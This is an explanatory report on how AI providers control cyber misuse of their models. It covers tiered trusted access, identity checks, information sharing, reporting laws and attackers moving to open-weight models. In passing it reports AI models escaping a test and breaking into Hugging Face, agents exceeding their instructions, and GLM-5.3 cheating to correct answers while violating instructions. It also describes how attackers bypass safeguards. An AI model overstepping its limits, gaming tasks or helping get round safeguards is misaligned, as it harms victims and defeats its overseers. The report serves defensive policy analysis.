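Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for the Specialized tier. Glasswing members move into this tier and don't need a new approval for current models, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) and Anthropic's pages. All three tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage.

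Anthropic gives its strongest models to all three tiers and varies the work that its classifiers allow. OpenAI varies both the work and the models by tier. An independent researcher can therefore use Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 to analyse malicious software with reduced safeguards, but has to use a weaker OpenAI model for the same job. Anthropic's approach is better for that researcher, but it relies more on the classifiers, because someone in the lowest tier who gets round them can use the most capable model.

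In October, Anthropic set a target of seven business days for answering every application. It now aims to answer Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though it warns of Red Team delays because of high demand. The Specialized tier has no target. Even with the two-day target, a hospital needs to apply before an incident to have access in time.

Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program. Flynn (2026), the company's vice-president for security and privacy, announced it on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. The program gives more than 650 partners access to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and a tool that finds and repairs flaws. Google gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. Partners must allow only their security staff to have access and must use protections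 such as multi-factor sign-in, which requires more than a password.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the aim is to give high-priority defenders an early advantage before new threats arrive. This is a reasonable argument for choosing a few large partners, since fixing widely used software protects millions of people outside the program. But it justifies only making other defenders wait, not excluding them permanently, and the early advantage does little for a small hospital that gets access after attackers have equally good tools.

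### What a passport doesn't prove

An identity check shows who someone is, which is only indirect evidence of what they intend. It would have hindered the GTG-1002 spies, who told Claude that they worked for security firms, but it would have been less useful against several other people whom providers and police have caught.

The alleged ringleader in the Seoul case had spent three years simulating attacks for a security company, which is the kind of experience a provider looks for. Another attacker claimed to have collected rewards for reporting flaws to two companies they had also extorted, and Anthropic's Defense tier is open to people who hunt for such rewards. North Korean workers passed job interviews at Western technology companies under false names, so a spy might do the same at a company that already has access.

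The check still deters some people, because someone who has handed over a passport and a selfie is easier for the police to find than someone with a throwaway email address. The deterrent is probably strongest for amateurs who live within reach of the police and weakest for foreign spies.

Permission to test a system is even harder to check. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. The requirement puts the rule in writing and gives Anthropic grounds to remove a team that breaks it, but the confirmation comes from the team itself. For proof, a provider would have to see the agreement and contact the system's owner for every test, which would be slow and would reveal which companies were testing their defences.

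An honest, authorised person can also cause harm if an AI agent goes beyond its instructions, as the experienced testers found in the study by Yu and colleagues. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's models escaped a test in summer 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Identity checks can't prevent this. OpenAI has instead trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a user sets, and it urges Daybreak members to have a separate system review an agent's riskier actions beforehand.

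### Stolen accounts

A hardware key protects well against phishing because it responds only to the genuine website. A criminal who lures a researcher to a fake login page gets nothing they can reuse. The key doesn't help if the researcher lends the account to somebody, or if malware controls a computer where the researcher is already signed in.

The secret keys that businesses' software uses to reach a model are another weak point. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. Defense Access now allows only keys that expire within seven days, so that attacker would have had to steal at least two more. From 15 December it won't allow these keys at all, and organisations in the two higher tiers already have to turn them off in Anthropic's developer console. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

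These are sensible responses to real thefts, and they should prevent many similar ones. However, they make the scheme harder to join, and criminals have more reason to attack approved accounts as the model those accounts can use improves.

Monitoring is the remaining protection, and in late October it caused a dispute between OpenAI and some members of Daybreak Blue. The company had told members with personal accounts that it would use their data to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some were angry because their work might train a product that competed with their own. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. This addresses the main complaint, but members who opt out have to trust OpenAI not to train on the data it uses to prevent abuse.

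### Who gets left out

When Blue and Red appeared, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* noted that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models. The schemes help defenders who can join. But an independent researcher who develops exploits to show that a flaw is serious can't apply for access for this work at either OpenAI or Anthropic, because both reserve it for organisations. OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals, but they can't apply for one.

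Small testing firms have a better chance. Anthropic accepts a firm recently credited with finding a flaw listed in the public catalogue of software flaws. Without that or similar proof, a firm needs at least two testers with professional certificates, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work for a client. A skilled person who has just started a business alone would probably fail. The rule is harsh on that person, but a criminal who could set up a company in a day would have more trouble faking a year of trading and two qualified employees.

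OpenAI mainly tries to reach smaller organisations through security firms. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners such as Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare, which can use the models in their products and in work for customers. Customers get the results without direct access to the models, which is good for security because they hold no powerful account that somebody might steal. But this helps only organisations that can pay for such a firm or already use one of its products.

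Money can reduce that problem. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, in the United States and abroad. Anthropic (2026) offers open-source projects free scans by its strongest models, and offers engineers and other help to operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. A free scan and a proposed repair may help a volunteer who maintains a widely used program more than an account they have to apply for. But the company then chooses what to scan for, and a researcher with an unusual idea still can't pursue it.

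People in poorer countries face several of these obstacles at once. They may have less money for a paid plan, a hardware key or a professional certificate, and their employers may have fewer of the documents that reviewers expect. Their country's laws may also count against them. In October Anthropic said that it considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could force the organisation to hand over its access. This risk is real, but an honest hospital security officer can't change their country's laws.

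Some of the access given to foreign governments so far has gone to well-funded allies. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a month. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to approve more organisations for its top tier, including some abroad. Attackers already choose victims all over the world, so a country that gets the models late faces the same attackers with weaker defences.

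### A company decides

There is no agreed definition of a defender, and the companies seem to use different ones. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might use the model for other purposes. OpenAI counts NATO's communications agency, which protects its own networks, as a defender. Both positions are defensible, but the same organisation can count as a defender with one company and not with another.

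Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the same company decides again. The providers also choose which security firms may build on their models, and Axios has called OpenAI and Anthropic "cybersecurity's kingmakers". Because the providers sell security tools too, they have a commercial interest in some of these choices.

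There is a case for letting the provider decide who gets fewer restrictions, because it is the one that can watch how people use the model and cut them off. If no company made these decisions, the public restrictions would apply to everyone or to no one. A government could issue licences instead, but applicants would then depend on that government's view of them, as they already do in Anthropic's top tier.

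Published criteria at least let outsiders challenge the rules. Anthropic's are quite detailed. Google had published none when it restricted an earlier security model in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Allowing appeals to someone outside the company would be a further improvement, particularly as these models become a normal part of defending a network.

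The schemes would be easier to judge if the companies published their results. Google says how many partners it has. OpenAI said it was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams when it introduced an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to gentic.news. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states on its programme page how many applicants it has approved or rejected, or how many approved accounts it has closed for abuse.

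Small differences in the missing numbers would change the conclusion. In the earlier example of a vetted service with 10,000 users, one attacker per thousand accounts added four successful attacks a year. One per hundred would add 40, twice as many as the public chatbot in that example. A count of rejections by country and type of applicant would show whether the schemes are closer to the 80% or the 20% in the table of illustrative cases. Providers could publish both the rate of attackers among accounts and the rejection counts without telling attackers how the checks work.

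## What do providers share with each other and with governments?

Trusted access, screening and bans all work within a single company, but an attack usually involves several. The criminal who wants the freight company's customer records could write the phishing email with one provider's chatbot, build the malicious program with another's coding agent, and rent a server and a web address from two more companies. The first provider would see a polite message about an unpaid invoice, and the second would see a password-collecting program that might be a security tester's. The freight company would see a break-in but wouldn't know that AI was involved.

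The Chinese-language group that OpenAI caught writing phishing emails with ChatGPT also researched what it could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the group went ahead or, if it did, which model it used.

Google had attack code that it thinks a language model helped to produce. It didn't think the model was Gemini, so it didn't have the conversation that led to the code. If the attackers used another company's chatbot, that company may still have the prompts without knowing what they led to.

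### What each recipient can do with the information

A provider that has investigated an account can share several kinds of information. Technical traces are the most concrete, such as the address of a fake login page or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Account details, such as an email address or a payment card, link one person's accounts at different companies. The provider can also describe how someone works, for example that they always claim to be testing security for a client. Or it can publish a report on a whole operation, usually without naming the victims.

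| Recipient | What helps it most | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rival provider | Account links, patterns of behaviour, ways round safeguards | Look for the same person among its own users; fix the same weakness |
| Security firm | Technical traces | Block the attacker in its customers' networks; connect separate break-ins |
| Victim | A warning, with the affected machines and passwords | Shut the intruder out and tell its own customers |
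| Police | Account and payment records | Identify and arrest a suspect; seize servers |
| Public | Case reports | Learn what attackers do; judge how the provider responded |

Security software can block a listed address automatically, but traces like this soon go out of date. The Russian group kept altering its malicious software until security products stopped detecting it, and each change would have made the previous fingerprint useless. Attackers' habits change more slowly, but someone has to interpret them, and the freight company probably doesn't employ analysts to do this as a large security firm does.

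Anthropic lists sharing as the last of six steps in its investigators' work and says it shares "when relevant", which it decides for itself. It published its account of the GTG-1002 espionage case about two months after it first noticed the activity. A public report that late can help other organisations recognise a similar attack, but victims need to know much sooner.

### Public threat reports

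OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on misuse of their models. OpenAI says in its February 2026 report that it aims to help the industry and wider society identify and avoid such threats.

There is some evidence that providers learn from each other's reports. In early 2025 Anthropic exposed a covert influence operation, and its report gave enough detail for OpenAI to link the operation to people it had disrupted the year before, under the name "A2Z". Neither company could have learned from its own records alone that the same people had moved from one chatbot to another. This is a single case and it involved propaganda, but a hacking group could switch chatbots in the same way.

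Security firms' reports help providers too. OpenAI connected Korean-language accounts to a known campaign through a report by the security company Trellix, and Chinese-language accounts through work by two others, Proofpoint and Volexity. Those firms had studied the phishing emails and malicious software that reached the targets, while OpenAI had the conversations in which people drafted such material.

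Attackers can also learn from public discussion of how to spot them. One scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many people online took as a sign of AI writing. A provider that publishes exactly how it caught someone may therefore be able to use that method only once. This is a good reason to give security firms the traces privately and the public a less detailed account, but a less detailed account is harder to check.

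Legislators also rely on these reports. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI companies support. In June 2026 he told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that groups linked to four countries had used advanced agents in cyberattacks. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) cites Google and Anthropic for this. Congress therefore sees mainly the cases that the companies chose to publish.

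Anthropic's contribution to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches was closer to a statistical study. Verizon announced the report on 19 May (*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026), two weeks before Anthropic published its longer analysis of the banned accounts. According to News Times (2026), Verizon concluded that AI so far mainly automates and scales up familiar techniques.

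A security manager can use that finding to decide what to spend money on, but not to recognise a particular attacker. Verizon could compare what attackers asked Claude for with what investigators find after break-ins, which no provider can do from its own logs alone. However, the AI data came from one company. If OpenAI and Google supplied the same kind of data, readers could tell whether a pattern applied to attackers in general or only to those who use Claude.

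### The Frontier Model Forum

Providers share more sensitive material in private. The Forum's six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- weaknesses in models, including ways round their safeguards
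- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks

The attacker who spent three weeks using a stolen key to reach Claude fits the second category. The criminal who attacks the freight company from an ordinary paid account doesn't clearly fit any of them, because the threat is to the company, not the model. Members might still share such a case, since the Forum's examples include "potential threat actors" and indicators of cyber threats. But the Forum focuses on risks specific to the most advanced AI, and most of the crimes providers have reported are more ordinary.

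Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of methods for bypassing safeguards, along with security flaws and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test material for dual-use requests. Bypass methods are probably the most useful thing for rivals to share, because a method that works on one company's model may work on another's, and the recipient can test it the same day.

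The Forum says that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't give an example or say how many warnings the companies exchanged. It planned to try sharing with other AI companies and was exploring how to share with governments. DeepSeek isn't a member, so OpenAI couldn't have used the agreement to warn it about the phishing group.

### Sharing with the US government

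Many developers have voluntary channels to the US government, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. Meserole wants policymakers to improve the existing channels instead of building new ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in March that information sharing between AI companies and government is essential, and noted that Anthropic's own monitoring had detected the GTG-1002 campaign. If Anthropic had not shared what it found, the authorities might have learned of the campaign much later or not at all.

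The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes a US law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government or one another. The act also exempts this sharing from antitrust law and keeps the information out of public records. Sharing is voluntary, but companies must remove personal information first.

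The act originally ran for ten years and expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since renewed it for short periods and let it lapse several times. The current renewal ends on 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want one that lasts until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the act again until 19 March (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026).

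A long renewal has support in both parties. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Matishak reports that Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, is expected to take over the committee in January. She has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, so its chances of passing should improve.

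It is hard to say how much the uncertainty has reduced sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of security companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", but thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). AI providers are fairly new to sharing, so they may be among the companies most affected. We also can't judge from Daniel's experience what a permanent expiry would do, because the short renewals have kept the protections in place much of the time.

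Companies may share little even with legal protection. Under the act, the government runs an automated system that sends warnings directly to participants' security equipment. Companies can contribute warnings, but most of them come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The act doesn't mention AI. The automated system handles technical signs that an attack is coming, under way or over. The address of the fake login page clearly qualifies. A note that somebody asked a chatbot for a convincing invoice email in six languages is less certain to qualify, and a cautious lawyer might tell the provider not to send it. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would like Congress to update them.

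The government also has to act on what it receives. Daniel said that the main federal cybersecurity agency was issuing fewer alerts, and blamed cuts to its staff and funding. Even if a provider promptly reported the freight company's attacker, the company might still get no warning.

### Privacy, competition and secrecy

Personal information is easy to remove from a list of malicious web addresses but much harder to remove from a chat log, where the attacker may have pasted thousands of stolen customer records next to the instructions that investigators want to see.

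Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful. In the earlier example of two automated checks, slightly more than half of the conversations still flagged after the second check were harmless. If the provider sent rivals the names of everyone still flagged, a malware analyst wrongly flagged by one company could lose access everywhere. Providers should share names only after a person has investigated, and should tell recipients to look for their own evidence before banning anyone.

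Competition law also makes companies cautious about sharing. If three rivals agreed to refuse the same customer, the customer might call it a boycott. If they compared what their next models could do, they might reveal commercial plans. The 2015 act covers information about cyber threats, but it isn't clear that it covers discussions of a model's abilities. The Forum set up its own legal arrangements to comply with antitrust law, and Meserole has asked the government for clearer guidance on antitrust and export controls.

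A provider that explains how somebody got round its safeguards also tells rivals how those safeguards work and that they failed. The Forum's agreement allows recipients to use the information only for safety and security, such as testing models, detecting misuse and repairing safeguards. This should help, although a company can't easily check whether a rival's engineers also use the information in ordinary product work.

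### No common language

Providers classify the same kinds of misuse differently. Anthropic's catalogue, the LLM ATT&CK Navigator, uses MITRE's numbered techniques. OpenAI's similarly named LLM ATT&CK Framework uses different categories, such as "LLM-Optimized Payload Crafting". Nobody could add the two companies' figures together without going back to the original cases.

Companies' different names for attackers cause a similar problem. Activity by Chinese-language accounts on OpenAI's services overlapped with that of a group that Proofpoint calls UNK_DROPPITCH and Volexity calls UTA0388. Anthropic gives groups GTG numbers, and Microsoft names them after weather. Analysts have to work out which names refer to the same people, and companies may draw the boundaries between groups differently.

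MITRE ATT&CK is the closest thing to a common language for describing attacks. In an analysis Anthropic published in June 2026, Guru and colleagues found that it had no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack, decides what to do next and acts without a person. Two companies could therefore exchange complete lists of GTG-1002's techniques and leave out the agent's role, which made the operation unusual.

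Anthropic said at the time that it was discussing changes with MITRE, and by October MITRE had added AI-enabled techniques. These entries help, but each describes a single action and doesn't show how independently an agent acted, which is a matter of degree. A useful record would also include how often a person stepped in and which decisions that person made.

### What the law requires companies to report

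All the sharing described so far is voluntary. The Forum distinguishes it from incident reporting, in which a company must notify an authority after a specific event. Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents".

| | Deadline for a report | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary, from January 2027 |
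| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised annual summary, from January 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Redacted reports of annual audits |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's law is already in force. The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day, but its audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois deadlines come from a summary of the bill by the Illinois Senate Democrats.

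The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, a cyberattack counts as an incident only if it meets two conditions. First, the model must have materially contributed to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Second, the model must have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The New York State Senate (2026) bill that amended the RAISE Act uses the same wording.

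The other three kinds of incident are even less like ordinary crime. One is injury caused by someone stealing or altering a model's files, and another is injury caused by a developer losing control of a model. The third is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, which doesn't include a user lying to a model.

Applying the two tests to some cases shows how little the duty covers.

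| Case | Enough damage? | Model acted without meaningful oversight? | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who sold ransomware written by Claude | No sign of it | No, the seller decided what to build | No |
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations | No, most demands were $500,000 or less | No, the criminal directed the operation | No |
| GTG-1002 espionage | No sign of it | No, people approved the main steps | No |
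| Invented: an agent left to itself shuts down hospitals and causes $2 billion in damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented: the same damage, but an expert approves each step | Yes | No | Probably not |

So neither law requires developers to report ordinary chatbot-assisted crime. The last row is harder to defend. For biological and chemical weapons, both laws count "expert-level assistance" to a person, but for cyberattacks they count only what the model does unsupervised. A developer could therefore have no duty to report a disastrous cyberattack that its model made possible if a human criminal was supervising the model.

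There are reasons to define incidents narrowly. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. The Forum warns that a broad definition would produce so many reports that officials might miss the serious ones. Anthropic banned more than 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in a year, so reporting each one separately would have meant more than two reports a day from one company. The Forum's members have an interest in this argument because they would have to write the reports, but the argument is still fair. Requiring providers to publish totals, such as accounts banned and victims warned, would avoid most of the paperwork.

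Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the Illinois law follows the other two states' laws in significant part. If it also follows their definitions, an auditor will mainly check how a company manages catastrophic risks, and could approve a company that is slow to notice extortionists using its chatbot.

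The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for reporting. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The act has no billion-dollar threshold, and it covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly. An attack that closed one hospital might qualify. It is less clear whether the theft of the freight company's records would, or how large a part the chatbot must have played.

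Victims can also have reporting duties. A US law from 2022 requires certain operators of critical infrastructure to tell the government about cyber incidents and ransom payments. A hospital might therefore have to report a break-in without knowing that a chatbot was involved, and the provider, which could know, wouldn't have to report anything. Providers' reporting duties in California and New York are only to the government, so neither state requires the provider to warn the hospital.

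### RAND's proposal for a shared database

Aguirre and colleagues, who ran RAND's trial with novices, recommend that AI developers and threat intelligence teams build a "widely accessible database" that links AI misuse with malicious cyber activity. They also want regulators to make developers report how much uplift their models could provide.

Public collections of AI incidents already exist, but they don't serve this purpose. One entry, the OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), covers all 832 of Anthropic's banned accounts at once. According to its AI-generated summary, the misuse disrupted critical infrastructure and contributed to major hacks, but a study of what people asked Claude to do can't establish that.

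RAND's database would need records from both sides of an attack. A provider might record an account building a password-stealing program with an unusual error in it on 3 March. A security firm might record finding the same error in a program on the freight company's computers on 10 March. Together, the records would suggest that the chatbot's code reached a victim, which neither organisation could tell from its own records.

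Some matches would be coincidences. With 10,000 suspicious accounts and 1,000 break-ins, there are ten million possible pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million matches by chance, the database will contain about ten false links, and if one in 100,000 does, it will contain about 100. If there are also 40 real links, a fifth of all links would be false at the first rate and more than two-thirds at the second. The database would have to record how distinctive each match was, since sharing an unusual error is much better evidence of a link than sharing a common hacking tool.

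The database could also help estimate how many attackers providers miss. For example, a provider might catch 100 attackers in a year, while investigators working for victims identify 50 attackers who used the same provider's chatbot. If 10 attackers appear on both lists, the provider caught a fifth of those the investigators found. If it also caught a fifth of all attackers, there were about 500 in total, and it missed about 400.

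This method assumes that the two lists are independent. But careless attackers are more likely to appear on both, and so is anyone the provider reported to the investigators. These two effects would increase the overlap and make the estimate of missed attackers too low. The estimate would then be a minimum, which would still be better than what is available now.

Somebody would have to decide who may see the records. A fully public database would show attackers which habits had given them away, and one limited to large companies would be little use to the freight company. One solution is to give vetted analysts the detailed matches and publish only the totals. The database would also need victims to contribute, and many of them don't know they have anything to report.

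## What happens when attackers turn to other models?

A shared database can hold only what someone was able to see. An attacker whom one provider refuses or bans can try a rival's chatbot, download an open-weight model, buy access from a reseller or use a stolen account. Critics of safeguards conclude that they delay a determined criminal by only an afternoon, while honest people like the hospital trainer face refusals indefinitely.

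In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe argues that attackers can now avoid the monitoring that came with the leading models. Providers logged everything, so one mistake could expose an attacker's methods and targets. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that can work through long tasks as an agent. A gang could retrain it to accept any request and run it in private. If Saxe is right, safeguards not only inconvenience honest users but also push skilled attackers out of providers' sight and keep the best tools from defenders.

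Routine crime may not even need a model that good. The amateur whose AI agents broke into 14 companies used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were no longer among the leading models. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, argues that the hacker could now get the same automation from a model running on a home computer.

### What criminals say they prefer

ReliaQuest (2026), a security company that follows criminal forums, found that forum users routinely complain about the safeguards on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT. One described GPT models as "unusable for a long time now". ReliaQuest says criminals now prefer open-weight models that don't refuse. Forum users admit that these models are weaker, but they like the privacy and the fact that no provider can cut them off mid-job. In early 2026, Check Point Research found similar motives among forum users of every skill level.

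Criminals' complaints about safeguards indicate that the safeguards are getting in their way, but some of the people they obstruct are clearly turning to other models.

We don't know how many attackers have switched to other models. According to Transmit Security, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that ChatGPT was mentioned on criminal forums 550% more often than any other model. Transmit Security thinks mainstream products remain the default because they are easy to use and need no equipment. Hughes and colleagues also found ChatGPT far ahead in their forum data. These findings mostly describe 2025, so criminals could have switched since. Mentions are also an imperfect measure of use, because they include complaints that ChatGPT has become unusable.

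Evidence of a move to private models is growing. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* describes more attackers running automated tools on their own machines in the first half of 2026. In July, ThreatDown found over 6,000 openly published models whose labels implied that they never refuse, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. The download figure is not a count of attackers or even of people, because software may download the same model many times and plenty of people want an unrestricted model for fiction or research. All these companies sell protection against attackers, which gives them a reason to emphasise the threat.

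Some criminals use models that other people have installed and failed to secure. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) summarises research by SentinelOne and Censys, which found hackers exploiting thousands of open models for scams, phishing and other crimes. The owner of the computer running the model pays for the electricity and may never look at the requests.

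### Ordinary models sold as hacking tools

Someone who can't set up a model can pay for one advertised as made for crime. According to the security company Rapid7, sellers offer subscriptions and private customer support, and promise uncensored answers. Most appear to repackage an open-weight model or pass the customer's requests to a commercial one, rather than build their own.

Buyers of specialised hacking tools often don't know that they are getting an ordinary language model. In December the Russian outlet CNews (2026) reported in *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* that the security company Positive Technologies had found sellers passing off such models to beginners as hacking software. Ordinary AI subscriptions cost $20 to $50 a month.

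In February Google described a service that claimed to run on an independent model but relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. Its customers' requests therefore still went to a big provider. If that provider finds and closes the seller's accounts, every customer loses access at once.

A buyer whose tool runs on a small open-weight model avoids the provider's controls but gets weaker help. Either way, the seller can read the buyer's requests, and a buyer who is cheated can't easily go to the police. The resale market is therefore a poor substitute for now. Rapid7 considers it far less mature and stable than the legitimate market.

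### Stolen accounts and keys

A stolen account lets an attacker use someone else's name and credit, which mainly helps them get around bans and identity checks. The model is the same, so it still refuses the same requests, and the classifiers still check its answers.

Attackers used stolen AI access for weeks at a time in several of Anthropic's cases, including the one linked to ShinyHunters and the month-long campaign against European political parties. How long they can do so probably depends on the victim. A small firm that normally spends $20 a day on AI will notice a bill for $2,000, but a company that normally spends $200,000 a day may not notice an extra $2,000. Thieves have good reason to prefer large customers, whose heavy traffic also makes an attacker's requests harder to pick out.

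Accounts with trusted access or zero data retention are especially valuable to a thief. A provider can limit the damage by making keys expire quickly, as Anthropic does for some verified users. Providers have no such control over a downloaded model, so open-weight models are the most serious part of the substitution argument.

### How far behind are downloadable models?

Supporters of safeguards reply first that the substitutes are less capable. Researchers usually express in months how far the best downloadable model trails the best closed model, which people can use only through a provider. A six-month gap means the best downloadable model performs about as well as the best closed model did six months earlier.

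The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap between open-weight and frontier models in July 2026, using short tasks and long simulated attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested GLM-5.2 separately. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated the gap for GLM-5.2's successor.

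| Measured by | Downloadable models | Gap in cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The gap seems to have narrowed since 2025, but the testers used different tasks, so it is unclear whether it is still narrowing. Even within the institute's study, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long attacks. *How far behind are open models?* compared general ability and found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, so the private figure may be more accurate.

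A gap of a few months between models can also mean a large difference in what they can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July. Kimi K3 was given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and did not use any of them to run its own commands, while the most capable models did so with 20 on average. In an attack on a simulated company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

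Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a few weeks later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the model can build complete attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could in April. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56, a difference small enough to be luck. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and would gain from limits on open models. But CAISI, which sells no products, also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

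These comparisons overstate how useful the closed models are to an attacker. CAISI and the AI Security Institute switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which an ordinary customer can't do. The public version of GPT-6 Astra carries out hardly any requests to demonstrate a flaw, so a less capable model that never refuses may already be more useful for that purpose. The gap in months is a better guide to when an unrestricted equivalent of today's best model will arrive.

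### Cost, skill and reliability

Substitutes can cost less. At developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack in the institute's tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, these prices are for models hosted by a company, which can monitor what its customers do.

Running a model privately costs more. Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2 needs eight H200s, data-centre chips far beyond the budget of someone like the mechanic. A criminal group that demands hundreds of thousands of dollars from each victim could afford them. Compressed versions of a model need less hardware, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer match the leading ones within a year. If that still holds, the mechanic's own computer will soon be able to run a model about as good as those in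 Lawfare's example, at least for general work.

Reliability is harder to judge because people use the word to mean both doing the work properly and staying available. In October, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on tests by the security company Irregular, in which the model succeeded at attacks with several stages but also violated instructions. An attacker who can't check the model's work may end up with a false success or a break-in that is easy to detect. But ReliaQuest's forum users call open models the stable option, meaning that nobody will interrupt their use. A professional may sensibly choose a mediocre tool over an excellent one if access to the excellent one could end suddenly.

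Attackers' skills and habits also keep them using familiar methods. In July, researchers told Axios that restricted access, high costs and little reason to change tactics had held criminals back from using AI, but that all three barriers were starting to fall (Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026)).

### Who gives up and who switches

Beginners like the mechanic are probably easier to deter than professionals. The effect of safeguards therefore depends on how good the other models are and how many attackers bother to switch to them.

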